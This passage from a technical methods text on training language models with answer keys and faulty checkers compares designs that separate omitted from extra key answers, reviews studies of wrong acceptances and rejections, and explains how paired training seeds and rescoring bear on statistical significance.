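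| Arm | Reward key |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | archetype, original, pilot |
| Omissions only | archetype, original |
| Extras only | archetype, original, pilot, copy, master, model, prototype, specimen, standard, template |
| Omissions and extras | archetype, original, copy, master, model, prototype, specimen, standard, template |

The subset effect is the undamaged arm's lead over the omissions-only arm, and the effect of the extras is its lead over the extras-only arm. If the two effects are additive, their sum will equal the undamaged arm's lead over the arm with both kinds of error. A larger lead means that each kind of error makes the other more harmful.

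The proof for subset keys implies that a large loss in the omissions-only arm would have to come from slow learning or poor transfer to new questions. If that arm finished close to the criterion-aligned arm's 91.1%, the omissions alone would have done little harm.

For some questions, the keys may have no word in common, which leaves the omissions-only key empty. The experimenter should drop those questions from all four arms. Otherwise, the arms would differ in how many questions can yield any reward, as well as in which answers earn it.

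The amounts of damage also differ, since the untrained policy gave the key's extras more often than the words the key omits. A larger effect from extras might only reflect this difference. Testing each kind of damage at several strengths, measured by how often it affects the scoring of the policy's answers, would allow a fairer comparison.

With synonyms, this design explains a loss in score but not in correctness, because extra answers such as *master* may be good ones. On the number task, where E equals T, the same four arms would measure correctness.

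No published study appears to have run this comparison on answer keys that list several correct answers. Gupta and Joshi tabulate 16 studies of training with faulty checkers. The faults include random errors, planted triggers and naturally weak tests, but none of the studies deletes some of the correct answers from a key that lists several. The full design is therefore a proposal, although several experiments have tested parts of it.

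Egashira and colleagues came closest, because they introduced wrong rejections and wrong acceptances in separate runs. But each of their questions had one correct number, and the checker rejected certain ways of presenting it. A policy can often change how it presents a number more easily than it can learn a different synonym.

Other studies varied wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections together, or used random errors. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% afterwards, even though, within each format, a correct answer was still more likely to earn reward than a wrong one. Because the checker made both kinds of error, the result can't show which caused the drop.

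*Rate or Fate?* varied the mix of random errors on a coding task while holding Youden's index fixed. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections, and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. Wrong acceptances may therefore do somewhat more harm than wrong rejections, though the errors in this test were random.

How an experimenter applies the damage can matter as much as its rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, scores in the coding experiments by Plesner and colleagues fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points when errors affected 10% of individual answers. Reversing the rewards for whole groups lowered scores less, even at a rate of 15%, perhaps because it doesn't mix true and false rewards within a group. A damage experiment should therefore report where the errors fall, and its results may not carry over to a different training set-up.

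### Training runs and measurement noise

With any of these designs, a claim about how a key affects training needs several runs. Two runs with the same key can end differently because the random seed affects things such as which answers the policy samples, so a difference between arms could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues scored each synonym policy on 34,560 answers, counting three repeats of the evaluation. That many answers measure one trained policy very precisely, but they are still evidence about a single training run. The natural unit of analysis is a pair of runs with the same seed, one trained on each key, compared by the difference between their scores.

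If the choice of key made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either arm. Six pairs would then have 2⁶, or 64, equally likely patterns of positive and negative differences. Only two of these, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the observed result, so the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With three pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. With five, it is 2/32, or 0.0625, so six is the smallest number of pairs that can give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

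The synonym and number experiments both have a p-value of 0.031, although the gap for synonyms is almost ten times the gap for numbers. Confidence intervals are more informative. A standard 95% interval, calculated from the spread of the six differences, runs from about 15.5 to 21.5 points for synonyms and from about 0.4 to 3.4 points for numbers.

The number experiment also shows how noisy scoring can mislead. Chen and colleagues first sampled eight answers to each of the 60 questions, or 480 per policy. At a score near 95%, the standard error is about 1 point for each arm and 1.4 points for the difference, while the gap was only about 2 points. They then rescored the same trained policies with 32 answers per question and three repeats.

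| Criterion-aligned arm's lead, in points | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 answers per question | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 32 answers per question, three repeats | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

In the fifth pair, an apparent 0.8-point loss became a lead of 0.05 points, which the table rounds to 0.1. The models had not been retrained, so the reversal came from measurement error. The error would also have affected the conclusion, since the same test on the first row gives a p-value of 0.0625. However, a lead of 0.05 points is effectively a tie, so "all six positive" overstates the result.

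After rescoring, repeated evaluations of the same policy differed by only about 0.18 points, while the leads still had a standard deviation of 1.4. Most of the remaining variation therefore comes from training, and sampling more answers would barely reduce it. Estimating the average lead to within half a point would take roughly 30 pairs of runs.

More seeds also can't show whether the result holds for other keys, because every run in the synonym experiment used the same file of model-written lists. The six pairs are good evidence about that file, but weaker evidence about model-written keys in general. The four other synonym policies add 12 pairs, all favouring the criterion-aligned arm. Treating them as independent would give a p-value below 0.001, but Chen and colleagues rightly decline to do this because those runs share their questions and keys. A broader claim needs keys from several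 models and, ideally, several sets of questions.

A claim that two keys work equally well needs a margin fixed in advance, as in Zhang's non-inferiority test.

### Which claim each design supports

| Design | Claim it can support | Main assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer set | One key leads to more correct answers than another on this task | The program reads and judges every answer correctly | How much of a gap on another task is real |
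| Exact answer set with planted criterion errors | Training on this faulty criterion inflates the score by a measured amount | The planted errors resemble real ones | How often real criteria have such errors |
| Blinded adjudication | The arms differ in correctness by a stated amount, within a margin | The judges' rules capture T, and their errors don't favour an arm | Why the arms differ |
| Crossed scoring | The order of the arms does or doesn't depend on which key scores them | The keys cover the same held-out questions | Any error that the keys share |
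| Controlled damage to the key | Omissions, extras or both cause the loss in score | The arms differ only in the planned damage | Whether a loss in score is a loss in correctness, unless E equals T |
| Several paired training runs | The difference is larger than chance variation between runs would explain | The pairs are independent and scoring noise is small | Whether the result holds for other keys and questions |
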